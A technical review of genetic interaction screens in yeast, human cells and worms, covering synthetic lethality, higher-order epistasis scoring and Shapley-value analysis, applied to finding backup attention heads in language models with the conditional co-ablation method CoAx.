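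The 2016 map by Costanzo and colleagues covered about 90% of yeast genes. It drew on 23 million double mutants and contained about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions at the intermediate cut-off. The average gene interacted negatively with about 100 others, or 2% of the genes tested against it. This rate is higher than in the 2004 data, probably because the newer score also detects mild defects and the map includes many more essential genes, which have about five times as many interactions as nonessential ones.

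Far fewer pairs are synthetic lethal. Costanzo and colleagues estimate that there are about 10,000 such pairs among nonessential genes, or roughly one in a thousand of the nonessential pairs they tested. If neural networks resemble yeast at all in this respect, a developer looking for a unit that can fully replace another should expect a frequency closer to that of lethal pairs.

### Screens in human cells

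Researchers can't cross human cells by mating them on plates, so they disable genes with CRISPR, in which a short guide RNA directs an enzyme to a chosen gene. They deliver a library of guides to a large population of cells and let the cells grow. Guides that disable important genes become rarer, and sequencing shows by how much. The usual measure is the log fold change (LFC), the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a guide's final abundance to its initial abundance. An LFC of −1 means the guide's abundance has halved.

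*Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest large map, which covers about 4 million gene pairs in the human cell line HAP1. The researchers made 222 cell lines, each lacking one query gene, and screened each against a library of about 17,000 genes. They compared each library gene's LFC in the query line with its LFC in normal cells. They report 88,933 interactions, about 2% of the pairs tested. The 4 million pairs are less than 3% of all possible pairs among the library's genes.

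Another design tests every pair within a smaller set. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* (2025) covers all 149,878 pairs among 548 DNA-repair genes. It pairs each guide with every other guide, and with 15 guides that target nothing as single-gene controls. This design requires researchers to already know which genes belong in the set. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* (2025) proposes choosing groups of genes with closely related functions, because interactions in yeast are concentrated in large groups like these.

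As with single knockouts, the result also depends on the cells' surroundings. *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions* (2026) compares interactions in ordinary conditions with those in cells under stress, where some interactions appear and others disappear.

### Duplicated genes

Duplicate genes, or paralogs, account for a small share of all genetic interactions. But *Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* (Chou, Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues, 2025) notes that two paralogs are far more likely to interact than two unrelated genes. Several groups have therefore built libraries that disable both members of a paralog pair in the same cell.

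The basic score is the difference between the observed and expected log fold change:

dLFC = LFC_AB − (LFC_A + LFC_B).

Adding LFCs multiplies the underlying fold changes, so the expected effect is multiplicative, as in yeast. Suppose disabling gene A alone gives an LFC of −0.2 and disabling gene B alone gives −0.3. The expected LFC for the pair is −0.5, which leaves about 71% of the initial abundance. If the observed LFC is −2.5, only about 18% remains, and dLFC, the observed LFC minus the expected, is −2.0.

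Whether −2.0 is unusual depends on how noisy the screen is and how strongly its knockouts affect growth. Chou and colleagues therefore fit a bell curve to the dLFC values from each cell line, after removing outliers, and treat it as the distribution for pairs that don't interact. With μ and σ for the curve's mean and standard deviation,

z = (dLFC − μ) / σ.

If μ is 0 and σ is 0.4, the example pair has a z-score of −5. Chou and colleagues count a pair as a hit if this score is below −2 and a separate z-score for the double knockout's overall effect on growth is also below −2. About 2.3% of a bell curve lies below −2, so about 44 of the 1,944 pairs they tested would meet the first condition by chance. The second condition should exclude many of these, because most double knockouts do little harm.

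Chou and colleagues conclude that about 50% overlap between good screens is a reasonable expectation. This figure comes from comparing different cell lines within the same study, not from separate laboratories repeating one experiment. It is based on the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of shared hits divided by the number of hits found in either screen. If two screens each find 100 hits and share 50, the coefficient is 50/150, or 0.33.

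Some of the disagreement reflects real biological differences between cell lines. In K562 cells, *KRAS* and *NRAS* are synthetic lethal. In A549 cells, which have a mutated *KRAS*, losing *KRAS* alone is already harmful, so the pair can't show the same interaction. Chou and colleagues can't yet tell how much of the other 50% comes from such differences and how much from errors.

Their error estimates are indirect. Of the 34 pairs that were hits in at least five screens, 32 had both genes active in more than 80% of cell lines, which suggests to them that about 5% of hits are false. But this check can only detect false hits that involve an inactive gene, and pairs found in at least five screens should be more reliable than those found in one. There is also evidence of missed pairs, since only 8 of 13 reference pairs were hits in at least three of the four cell lines.

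### Why most uncorrected hits are false

A threshold of p < 0.05 is unreliable in a large screen because hundreds of thousands of pairs could pass it by chance. Suppose that a screen covers 600,000 pairs, of which 4,000 truly interact, and that it detects 70% of those, or 2,800. If 5% of the other 596,000 pairs also pass the test by chance, they add 29,800 false hits, so 91% of all hits are false.

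The table compares this rule with some alternatives. It assumes that errors in repeated screens are independent and, for simplicity, that a stricter threshold detects just as many true interactions, though in practice it would detect fewer.

| Rule for a hit | True hits | False hits | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 5% chance of error per pair | 2,800 | 29,800 | 91% |
| At least two of three such screens | 3,136 | 4,321 | 58% |
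| All three screens | 1,372 | 75 | 5% |
| One screen, 0.1% chance of error per pair | 2,800 | 596 | 18% |

Follow-up tests can fail to confirm most of the interactions a genetic screen finds. *An interactional network of genes involved in chitin synthesis in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes a study of how yeast makes chitin, a component of its cell wall. Researchers ran three screens per query gene and found about 1,800 potential interactions, but follow-up tests confirmed only 333 of them, less than a fifth.

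Statisticians have two common ways to correct for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 600,000, or about 0.00000008. It makes even one false hit unlikely, but it also rejects many true interactions. The other approach controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of hits that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

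p_k ≤ (k / m) × q,

where q is the FDR the researcher will accept. All pairs up to that rank count as hits. If q is 5% and the procedure accepts 3,000 of 600,000 pairs, the highest accepted p-value is at most 0.00025. At that threshold, chance would produce at most about 150 false hits, which is 5% of 3,000.

Researchers usually combine a significance cutoff with a minimum effect size. *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell* used an FDR below 10%, which could leave nearly 9,000 false hits among its 88,933. *The amino acid substitution affects cellular response to mistranslation* required ε below −0.2 and a corrected p-value below 0.05. The researchers then rebuilt the double mutants to check them.

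Choosing better candidates also reduces the share of false hits. If 20% of the tested pairs truly interact, as among neighbours in the 2004 yeast network, a test that detects 70% of interactions and has a 5% false-positive rate gives hits of which only about 22% are false. Narrowing the candidates first would also help a search for backups in a neural network. For example, the experimenter could test only later units that respond when the primary unit's signal changes.

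### Replicates and missed pairs

Repeating a screen shows how much of its result is random. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo and colleagues screened 40 queries at least five times each, which gave five measurements for each of about 120,000 double mutants. They treated an interaction as true if it appeared in at least two of the five screens. They calculated each screen's precision, the share of its hits that were in this set, and its recall, the share of the set that it found. Negative interactions that recurred more often were also more likely to join genes with a shared biological role, which is partly independent evidence that they are real.

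But an error that occurs every time will pass this test. Deleting one yeast gene can damage its neighbor, so the experimenter may attribute an interaction to the wrong gene in every replicate. Usaj and colleagues identified 392 genes, fewer than 7% of those tested, whose results may have this problem. *Genetic interactions derived from high-throughput phenotyping of 6589 yeast cell cycle mutants* adds that, even without an interaction, colonies may be small because the strains mate badly or form few viable spores.

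A better check is to repeat the removal with a different method. Billmann and colleagues rescreened five query genes using about 30 new guides for each of roughly 1,200 library genes, and found the same pattern of positive and negative interactions, so side effects of particular guides are unlikely to explain the results. Similarly, someone ablating a network could repeat a mean ablation experiment with resample ablation to see whether the interaction depends on the replacement value.

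Missed interactions are harder to count. Tong and colleagues found new ones each time they repeated a screen, and they estimate that 17–41% of the true interactions were still missing. *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell* (Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues, 2010) reported about 170,000 interactions among 5.4 million gene pairs but recovered only about 35% of the negative interactions already in the literature. Only about 30% of genes served as queries, which may explain part of the gap.

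Incomplete knockouts are a common reason that screens miss backup genes. Suppose two paralogs each supply 50 units of a protein, and the cell needs 25. Deleting both is fatal, but reducing each to 30% of its normal output leaves 15 + 15 = 30 units, so the cell survives and the screen misses the backup. Costanzo and colleagues found a similar problem with mutations designed to reduce the output of essential genes. Only 25% of these mutations lowered fitness by more than 5%, and most showed fewer interactions than temperature-sensitive mutations did.

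Billmann and colleagues checked whether their knockouts were complete by including guides against the query genes themselves in their library. If a query gene is already fully disabled, targeting it again should do no further harm, and the resulting positive score should be larger for genes that matter more to growth. They found this pattern, which indicates that the vast majority of their query lines had lost the gene's function entirely. In a neural network, an edit that only weakens a route could hide a backup, just as a partial knockout could. Ablating the edited units again would show whether they still contribute.

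Living cells can also recover during the experiment. Double mutants that grow poorly are under strong selection, so a new mutation or an extra chromosome that restores growth can take over the colony. The screen then records the double mutant as healthy. A neural network can't recover this way during an ablation test, because its weights are fixed, but it can during retraining.

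## Knocking out three or more parts at once

A pairwise screen can't detect a set of three genes that can each do the same job, because only the triple mutant fails. Geneticists have searched for such sets in living yeast and human cells and, at greater depth, in computer models. Most of these studies test a sample of the combinations, because there are usually too many to test them all.

### Triple mutants in yeast

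In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (2018), Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues extended the yeast array method by starting from query strains with two mutations. They crossed 182 of these double mutants with an array of 1,182 strains, each carrying one other mutation. The array covered about 20% of yeast genes, which they picked to represent the rest of the genome.

They also crossed each query's two single mutants with the same array. If the query lacks genes A and B, and an array strain lacks C, the three crosses give the fitness of the triple mutant and of the double mutants AC and BC. Both double mutants are necessary controls because if C interacted only with A, the triple mutant would grow poorly even though B played no part.

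Of the 195,666 triple mutants, 3,196 (1.6%) had a negative three-way interaction, meaning they grew worse than expected from the single and double mutants. The rate for pairs in the same experiment was 2.3%. After checking one query in detail, Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the hits were false and that the screen missed about 40% of the real interactions.

In about two thirds of the three-way interactions, at least two of the genes already interacted as a pair, and the extra mutation made the defect worse than expected. Only about one third involved genes with no pairwise interaction in the control screens, which is the pattern that three interchangeable genes would produce. Three-way interactions were about 25% weaker than pairwise ones.

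Query pairs whose two genes had similar pairwise interaction partners tended to have more three-way interactions, although the correlation was only 0.41. A search that relies on this similarity to choose query pairs will probably do worst at finding genes whose backup is so complete that they have few pairwise interactions to compare.

### The hundredfold estimate

Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples. To estimate how many of the triples interact, Kuzmin and colleagues grouped 151 of their query pairs by how strongly the two genes interact, how many partners they have and how similar those partners are. They then assumed that every other gene pair has as many three-way interactions as the average query pair in its group.

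This gave about 100 million negative three-way interactions, compared with about 600,000 negative pairwise ones. Kuzmin and colleagues describe the difference as roughly a hundredfold. They consider this estimate conservative because their groups cover only about a quarter of the possible triples, but it is still a large extrapolation from 151 pairs.

Three-way interactions outnumber two-way ones only because there are 2,000 times as many triples as pairs. A random triple is about a third as likely to interact as a random pair, so someone testing random triples would find fewer interactions per test than someone testing random pairs.

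Interactions between genes also limit how much of a genome can be deleted at once. About 20% of yeast genes are essential individually. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that for a yeast cell to grow at a normal rate, a minimal genome would need more than 70% of all genes once pairwise interactions are counted, and perhaps nearly all of them once three-way interactions are included.

### Duplicate genes as queries

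*Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020) describes a second screen, which used pairs of duplicate genes as queries. An ancestor of yeast duplicated its whole genome about 100 million years ago, and 551 of the resulting gene pairs survive. The researchers deleted both members of 240 pairs and crossed the double mutants with much the same array as before. They tested 256,861 triple mutants and found 2,466 negative three-way interactions.

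If two duplicates back each other up, deleting either one should reveal few interactions with other genes, while deleting both should reveal many. The researchers measured this with the trigenic interaction fraction:

fraction = three-way interactions / (three-way + pairwise interactions),

counting only negative interactions that involve the pair. A pair with 17 three-way and 3 pairwise interactions would score 0.85. This is about the score of *MRS3* and *MRS4*, which both encode proteins that carry iron into mitochondria.

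Of the 161 pairs with enough interactions to score, 47 had a high fraction and 114 had a fraction below 0.4. Kuzmin and colleagues conclude that about a third of the pairs still overlap substantially in function and that the rest have mostly diverged. *PARPAL*, a database of duplicate yeast proteins, provides direct evidence of a response to gene loss in one high-scoring pair, *GGA1* and *GGA2*. When *GGA2* is missing, the Gga1 protein moves from the main body of the cell to the Golgi, a protein-sorting compartment.

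### Two formulas for one triplet

Both screens scored each triple mutant with

τ = f_ijk − (f_i f_j f_k + ε_ij f_k + ε_ik f_j + ε_jk f_i),

where f is fitness and ε is the pairwise interaction score, as before. The expression in brackets is the fitness expected from the single mutants, adjusted for the three pairwise interactions. A τ below −0.08 counts as a negative interaction if it is also statistically significant.

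Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, call this formula chimeric because it mixes two scales. It assumes that the effects of mutations multiply, but it measures departures from that assumption by subtraction. They recommend a formula that uses ratios throughout:

M = (f_ijk f_i f_j f_k) / (f_ij f_ik f_jk).

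Here a value below 1 is a negative interaction and a value above 1 is a positive one.

For pairs, the two approaches always agree on the sign. For triplets they may not. Suppose that every single mutant has a fitness of 0.9, every double mutant 0.5 and the triple mutant 0.1. Each ε is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, so

τ = 0.1 − (0.729 − 3 × 0.31 × 0.9) = 0.1 − (−0.108) = +0.208,

M = (0.1 × 0.729) / 0.125 = 0.58.

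For a triple mutant with a fitness of 0.1, the chimeric formula gives a positive interaction and the multiplicative formula gives a negative one. The chimeric formula predicts a fitness of −0.108, which is impossible, so even a dead triple mutant would get an interaction score of +0.108. The multiplicative formula predicts 0.171, so the triple mutant is less fit than expected.

The same thing happened with *NUP53*, *ASM4* and *NUP145*, a real triplet from the 2020 screen whose proteins are all part of the nuclear pore. Its τ was +0.25 and its M was 0.684.

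Chitra and colleagues rescored 7,957 triplets from that screen and classed each as positive, negative or ambiguous. About 12% (942) changed category. Only 10 of these went from positive to negative and none went the other way, although Chitra and colleagues describe all 942 as changes of sign. The other 932 moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and the largest group, 466, went from ambiguous to negative. Of the 1,618 triplets that were negative under the chimeric formula, 1,527 stayed negative.

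The change still matters for some genes. *SKI7* and *HBS1* had only 13 three-way interactions in the 2020 analysis, which Kuzmin and colleagues took as a sign that the two genes had diverged. The multiplicative formula adds 15 more, mostly with genes of related function, so the pair may overlap more than the researchers thought.

The formulas disagree more often as the number of interacting parts grows. When Chitra and colleagues drew fitness values at random between 0 and 1, the signs differed for 28% of three-way, 43% of four-way and 48% of five-way interactions. For five-way interactions, then, knowing the sign from one formula barely helps predict the sign from the other. The rate of disagreement varied widely in real data. In a study of antibiotic combinations, the chimeric formula disagreed with an additive one on about 14% of five-way interactions, while for variants of one bacterial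 protein, the chimeric and multiplicative formulas disagreed on more than 60%.

The multiplicative formula seems the better choice for fitness, but it divides by the fitness of the double mutants, so it is very sensitive to measurement error when one of them barely grows and can't be used if one is dead. One triplet in the yeast data has an M of 75 and a τ of −0.03, because the triple mutant grew more than 100 times as well as one of the double mutants. Chitra and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that this positive interaction is real, though the exact value of 75 probably means little.

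Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative formula into a series of additions and subtractions. The same form suits a language model's logit margin, m, if separate contributions to the margin add:

interaction = m_ijk − (m_ij + m_ik + m_jk) + (m_i + m_j + m_k) − m_0,

where m_0 is the margin of the intact model. Scoring one triplet takes eight measurements, and each further unit doubles the number.

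### How deep backups go

Simulations can test much larger sets. Deutscher and colleagues used flux balance analysis, which treats a cell's metabolism as a list of chemical reactions with adjustable rates. The computer solves

maximise c · v, subject to S v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u,

where v lists the reaction rates, S records what each reaction produces and consumes, l and u are limits on the rates, and c selects the goal, such as growth. The condition S v = 0 means that the cell uses up every internal compound as fast as it makes it. To simulate a knockout, the researchers disable the reactions that depend on the gene and solve the problem again.

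In earlier work with such a model, the group searched for what it called essential sets of genes. *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis* points out that these are equivalent to minimal cut sets, with growth as the disabled function. The group called the depth of a gene's backup its k-robustness. A gene that is essential alone has a depth of one, a gene that is essential only as part of a pair has a depth of two, and so on.

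The largest essential set found had eight genes. Of the metabolic genes, 74% took part in processes essential for growth, whereas single knockouts had identified only 13%. So most of the genes that looked dispensable in this model had a role that other genes could cover.

These depths may be overestimates for a living cell. Flux balance analysis finds the best possible set of reaction rates after every knockout, but a real cell may not switch on the reactions those rates require. In this respect, the simulation is more like retraining a language model after an ablation than testing it with its weights fixed.

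Deutscher and colleagues (2008) simulated every pair of nonessential genes, along with random samples of two million triples and two million sets of four, and counted only minimal lethal sets. The number of lethal sets rose about tenfold with each additional gene per set, but their share of all possible sets fell. They estimated about 200,000 lethal sets of four. The model's 518 nonessential genes form about 3 billion sets of four, so only about one in 15,000 is lethal. A random sample of two million would contain roughly 135 lethal sets, which is enough to estimate the total but leaves nearly all the individual lethal sets unidentified.

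### Dividing the credit

A list of 200,000 lethal sets doesn't show how much each gene matters. Deutscher and colleagues summarised the effects of many knockouts with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the participants.

Imagine starting with every gene disabled and restoring them one at a time in a random order. A gene's contribution in that order is the improvement in performance when it comes back. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

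γ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of genes, v is performance, S is the set of genes restored before gene i, and the sum runs over all n! orders. The values of all the genes add up to the difference in performance between the intact system and one with every gene disabled.

For example, suppose a function needs gene A and at least one of genes B and C. Restoring A completes the function whenever B or C has already been restored, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Restoring B completes it only in the order A, B, C.

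| Gene | Effect of a single knockout | Average with at most two genes disabled | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The middle column uses a limited version of the same average, in which at most k genes (here two) are disabled at once. Comparing different values of k shows how much a test with a small k misses. In this example, single knockouts miss B and C completely, but testing pairs is enough to find both.

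The 619 genes can be knocked out in far too many orders to try them all, so Deutscher and colleagues sampled the orders, using between 100,000 and a million simulated knockout experiments per analysis. For overall growth, the Shapley analysis found 215 genes with a significant contribution, compared with 131 from single knockouts. These counts imply that single knockouts missed 39% of the contributing genes, slightly more than the third that Deutscher and colleagues report. The 101 individually essential genes accounted for about 95% of the total contribution.

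The gap was wider for narrow tasks. Across 41 of them, single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one task, while the Shapley analysis linked 341. For some tasks, single knockouts found only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for only 40% of the total contribution. Depending on the task, the researchers had to disable 4 to 10 genes at a time to get accurate values.

The 215 genes are about 35% of the model, far less than the 74% that took part in essential processes in the earlier simulation. The models differ somewhat, but the method may also explain part of the gap, because a gene with seven backups matters in so few of the possible orders that its Shapley value may be too small to distinguish from zero. The value also doesn't identify a gene's backups, so someone trying to remove a function would learn which genes are involved but would still have to work out which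 ones to disable together.

### Deleting random subsets

Celaj, Gebbia and colleagues (2019), in *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network*, tested large combinations of gene deletions in living yeast by focusing on 16 genes. These genes encode transporters, most of which pump drugs out of the cell or into storage. The researchers crossed a strain lacking all 16 genes with a normal strain, so each offspring lacked a random subset. They then measured how well 5,353 of these strains grew in each of 16 drugs.

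This design is efficient because the same strains provide data on every set of five genes. An offspring has about an even chance of lacking any one gene, so roughly one strain in 32, or about 170 strains, should lack any given set of five. The main drawback was that the genotype recorded for each gene was only about 93% accurate. If the errors are independent, the genotypes for any five genes would all be correct in only about 70% of strains, which would make higher-order effects harder to measure.

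The researchers found interactions among as many as five genes. Four of the pumps seemed to back each other up against the cancer drug mitoxantrone, because strains lacking all four were more sensitive to it than expected from the strains lacking any three. Deleting *SNQ2* or *PDR5* alone had some effect, but deleting *YBT1* or *YOR1* mattered mainly when those two were also gone.

Some deletions made the yeast more resistant. Snq2 is the main pump against the fungicide benomyl, and deleting its gene reduced resistance by 20%. But deleting *PDR5* increased resistance by 13%, and deleting both *PDR5* and *YOR1* increased it by 21%. The other two pumps probably hold back Snq2 in normal yeast, much as some attention heads lower the logit of the right answer in an intact language model.

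Deleting random subsets works here because yeast can grow even with all 16 transporters removed. If disabling half the units under study usually destroyed the function, most strains would give the same result, and the experiment would show little about which combinations matter.

### Every pair and triplet of worm neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that a computer can test the removal of every pair and triplet. Towlson and Barabási (2019) did this with the worm's wiring diagram in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*. They calculated how many of the worm's 95 body muscles the touch-sensing neurons could control independently. The number was 89 in the intact diagram, and they counted an ablation as harmful if it lowered this number.

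Twenty neurons were essential individually. Of the 38,781 possible pairs, 5,428 lowered the number of controllable muscles when removed, but nearly all of these included one of the twenty. Only 57 pairs (about one in 680) were new, meaning neither neuron mattered by itself. Of the 3,580,779 possible triplets, 732,952 lowered the number, but only 46 (about one in 78,000) were new.

The wiring explains many of these results. One group of four muscles receives signals from only six neurons. Removing any two of the six leaves four signals for four muscles, which is enough, but removing any three leaves too few. Six neurons form 20 triplets, so this group accounts for 20 of the 46. In a case like this, counting triplets makes the backups look more varied than they are.

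There were fewer new triplets than new pairs, unlike in yeast. The number of sets evidently doesn't have to grow with the number of parts in each set, and it depends on how the system is built and what counts as failure.

Towlson and Barabási predicted these results from the worm's wiring and didn't remove any neurons from living worms. Their method ignores how strong each connection is, and losing independent control of one muscle out of 89 might not visibly change how a worm moves. Earlier experiments show that real nervous systems can have layered backups. In one that they cite, researchers destroyed four classes of sensory neuron in worm larvae, and the larvae then entered a dormant state whatever their surroundings. Destroying smaller subsets of the four didn't have this effect.

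### Disabling up to four genes in human cells

In human cells, the difficulty is getting several knockouts into the same cell. *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* (Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced in4mer, a method based on Cas12a, a CRISPR enzyme that can work with several guide RNAs delivered as one string.

The researchers first tested how long the string could be. They built all 128 combinations of a seven-guide string in which each position targeted either a gene the cell needs or one it doesn't. Guides in the first four or five positions worked reliably, but those in positions six and seven were less effective. This was still true when the researchers reversed the order of the guides, so the drop was due to position rather than the guides themselves. They settled on four guides per string, which can disable up to four genes.

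Their main library has about 49,000 strings, which target individual genes across the genome, along with 4,435 pairs, 376 triples and 100 sets of four. All of these sets are families of duplicate genes, where backup is most likely, so the library can't show how common higher-order interactions are among unrelated genes. As a check, the researchers looked at 12 pairs that were consistently synthetic lethal in earlier screens, and 9 showed a strong interaction in one cell line.

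Knockouts are probably less complete for larger sets of genes. A string aimed at one gene can use all four guides on it, but a string aimed at four genes has only one guide for each. If every guide worked in 90% of cells, only 66% of cells would have all four genes disabled. The rest would keep at least one working gene, and their survival could make a lethal set look harmless.

### High order without backup

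A trait can depend on many genes without having any backup. In *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait in Yeast*, Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014) crossed two yeast strains that both form smooth colonies, and about 2% of the offspring formed rough ones. They traced the rough trait to particular versions of five genes, which had to occur together. Deleting any one of the five from a rough strain made its colonies smooth.

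One partial exception involved the gene *END3*. Some rough offspring had the "wrong" version of it, and variants at two other places in the genome made up for this. But deleting *END3* from these offspring still made their colonies smooth, so the variants could compensate for the "wrong" version but not for the gene's absence.

The rough trait involves at least five genes, yet its minimal cut sets contain only one gene each. The four pumps that protect yeast against mitoxantrone are closer to the opposite case, since each provides some protection without the others. Both arrangements count as high-order interactions, although only the drug resistance is robust to losing a single gene.

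The interaction score alone can't always distinguish units that back each other up from units that are all necessary. For example, suppose a network scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If any one of three units is enough for a correct answer, the network fails only when all three are ablated, and the additive three-way formula gives an interaction of 0 − 3 + 3 − 1 = −1. If all three units are necessary, every ablation causes failure, and the interaction is 0 − 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The scores are identical, although removing the capability takes three ablations in the first network and one in the second. The results of the single and double ablations distinguish the networks, since none of these ablations causes failure in the first and all of them do in the second.

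## Joint ablation experiments in neural networks

A trained network is easier to test than a yeast cell in one respect, because an experimenter can switch off any set of units within seconds and restore them exactly afterwards. But as in genetics, there are too many sets to try them all. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), a method from Gong and colleagues, avoids most of this work by starting from a route the experimenter already knows. It removes that route and ranks the remaining units by how much their importance has grown.

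### How CoAx works

The experimenter supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and a list of candidate units. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate in turn, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.

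Each candidate's score is the size of its effect in step 4 minus the size of its effect in step 2. Gong and colleagues measure size with

E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²,

averaged over the prompts. Here v_i is the change in the logit of token i, p_i is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities as they were, and subtracting v̄ removes any such shift. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer.

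CoAx is a conditional screen: it first removes a chosen primary set of units, then removes each remaining unit in turn. The primary set corresponds to the query strain in a yeast array. A unit that matters equally before and after the primary set is removed scores zero, however important it is. The units with the highest scores are the most likely to be backups.

When the name movers are the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, and the procedure evaluates the model 284 times. With 48 prompts, a full pass over GPT-2 small took about six seconds on one graphics processor, and a pass over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took six minutes.

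### Interactions of every order

Let d(M) be the change in the logits when the experimenter ablates a set of units M. For a single unit, the interaction I(u) is simply its effect, d(u). For a larger set it is, as before, the part of the joint effect that the smaller subsets don't account for:

I(a,u) = d(a,u) − I(a) − I(u),

I(a,b,u) = d(a,b,u) − I(a,b) − I(a,u) − I(b,u) − I(a) − I(b) − I(u).

It follows that the joint effect of any set is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, including the single units. Suppose the primary set contains a and b, and the candidate is u. Then

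d(a,b,u) = I(a) + I(b) + I(a,b) + I(u) + I(a,u) + I(b,u) + I(a,b,u),

d(a,b) = I(a) + I(b) + I(a,b).

Step 4 measures the difference between these two lines. The terms without u cancel, leaving I(u) + I(a,u) + I(b,u) + I(a,b,u). Subtracting u's effect in the intact model, I(u), leaves the sum of all the interactions between u and the primary set. With three name movers there are seven such interactions (three pairs, three triples and one set of four), and the experimenter gets their total without measuring each one separately.

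The total doesn't show which interactions produced it, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel. The CoAx score differs slightly from this total because it subtracts the sizes of two effects rather than the effects themselves. For a unit with no effect in the intact model, the score equals the size of the total.

A conditional pass can still miss backups. If two silent units can each replace the whole primary set, ablating either one leaves the other to compensate, so both score zero.

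### Why a silent backup looks irrelevant

To prove that a silent backup can look just like an irrelevant unit in the intact model, Gong and colleagues use a small artificial model whose output is

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is a pattern of logits that favours the right answer. The value of q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the experimenter ablates it. Another unit, n, also has an activation of 1, but it doesn't appear in the formula and so has no effect on anything.

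In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating either the backup or n leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a unit, is zero for both, and their activations are equal. Any score based only on ablation effect, gradient and activation must therefore give both units the same value.

After the primary set is ablated, q is 0 and the bracket equals b, which is 1, so the answer survives. Ablating the backup now destroys the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

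The proof shows that such backups are possible, but not that they are common. It also does not rule out methods that compare units with one another or read the weights. This matters for GPT-2 small, whose backup heads were already contributing before anyone removed the name movers.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues checked whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

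| Ranking method | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| CoAx | Both, compared | 0.941 |

Most of CoAx's advantage over the gradient-based score comes from comparing the two states. When the researchers applied the same before-and-after subtraction to that score, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

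The fourth row suggests that these backups are less hidden than the gap between 0.665 and 0.941 implies. Heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers are likely to be backups, and an experimenter can measure this correlation without removing anything. But the eight heads that rank highest on this measure were a worse substitute for the documented backups than CoAx's top eight. Removing these correlated heads along with the name movers gave margins that differed from those in the documented removal by 1.79 logits on average, compared with 0.99 for CoAx's heads.

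When only 8 of 141 candidates are backups, a ranking with a high AUC can still have many errors near the top. CoAx's top eight contained four of the documented backups, and its top twenty contained about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that the original study missed. When the researchers removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups instead.

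The result depends heavily on removing the right primary set. The researchers sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance. An incomplete set did less harm, and removing only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74. A developer can therefore use CoAx after identifying only part of the main route, but will probably get a useless list if the route is wrong.

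Gong and colleagues also used the heads to fill a gap in the known circuit. They measured how much the margin falls when the name movers are removed, once in the full model and once with only the circuit's heads active. The difference between the two falls is the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 logits for a circuit without the backups, 0.24 after they added CoAx's top eight heads, and 0.50 after they added eight random heads instead. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an even lower figure, 0.18, but selected just one documented backup, so low incompleteness is weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

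### Other circuits and models

The results were much weaker outside this test. Gong and colleagues removed four primary sets of heads: the name movers, the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name, the heads that detect repeated tokens, and the heads that continue repeated sequences. They used three sets of prompts for each, making 12 cases. They then froze each remaining head at its normal output and measured how much further performance fell, which shows how much repair that head had been providing.

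The rank correlation between this repair and the CoAx score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the heads that detect repeated tokens, it was 0.030.

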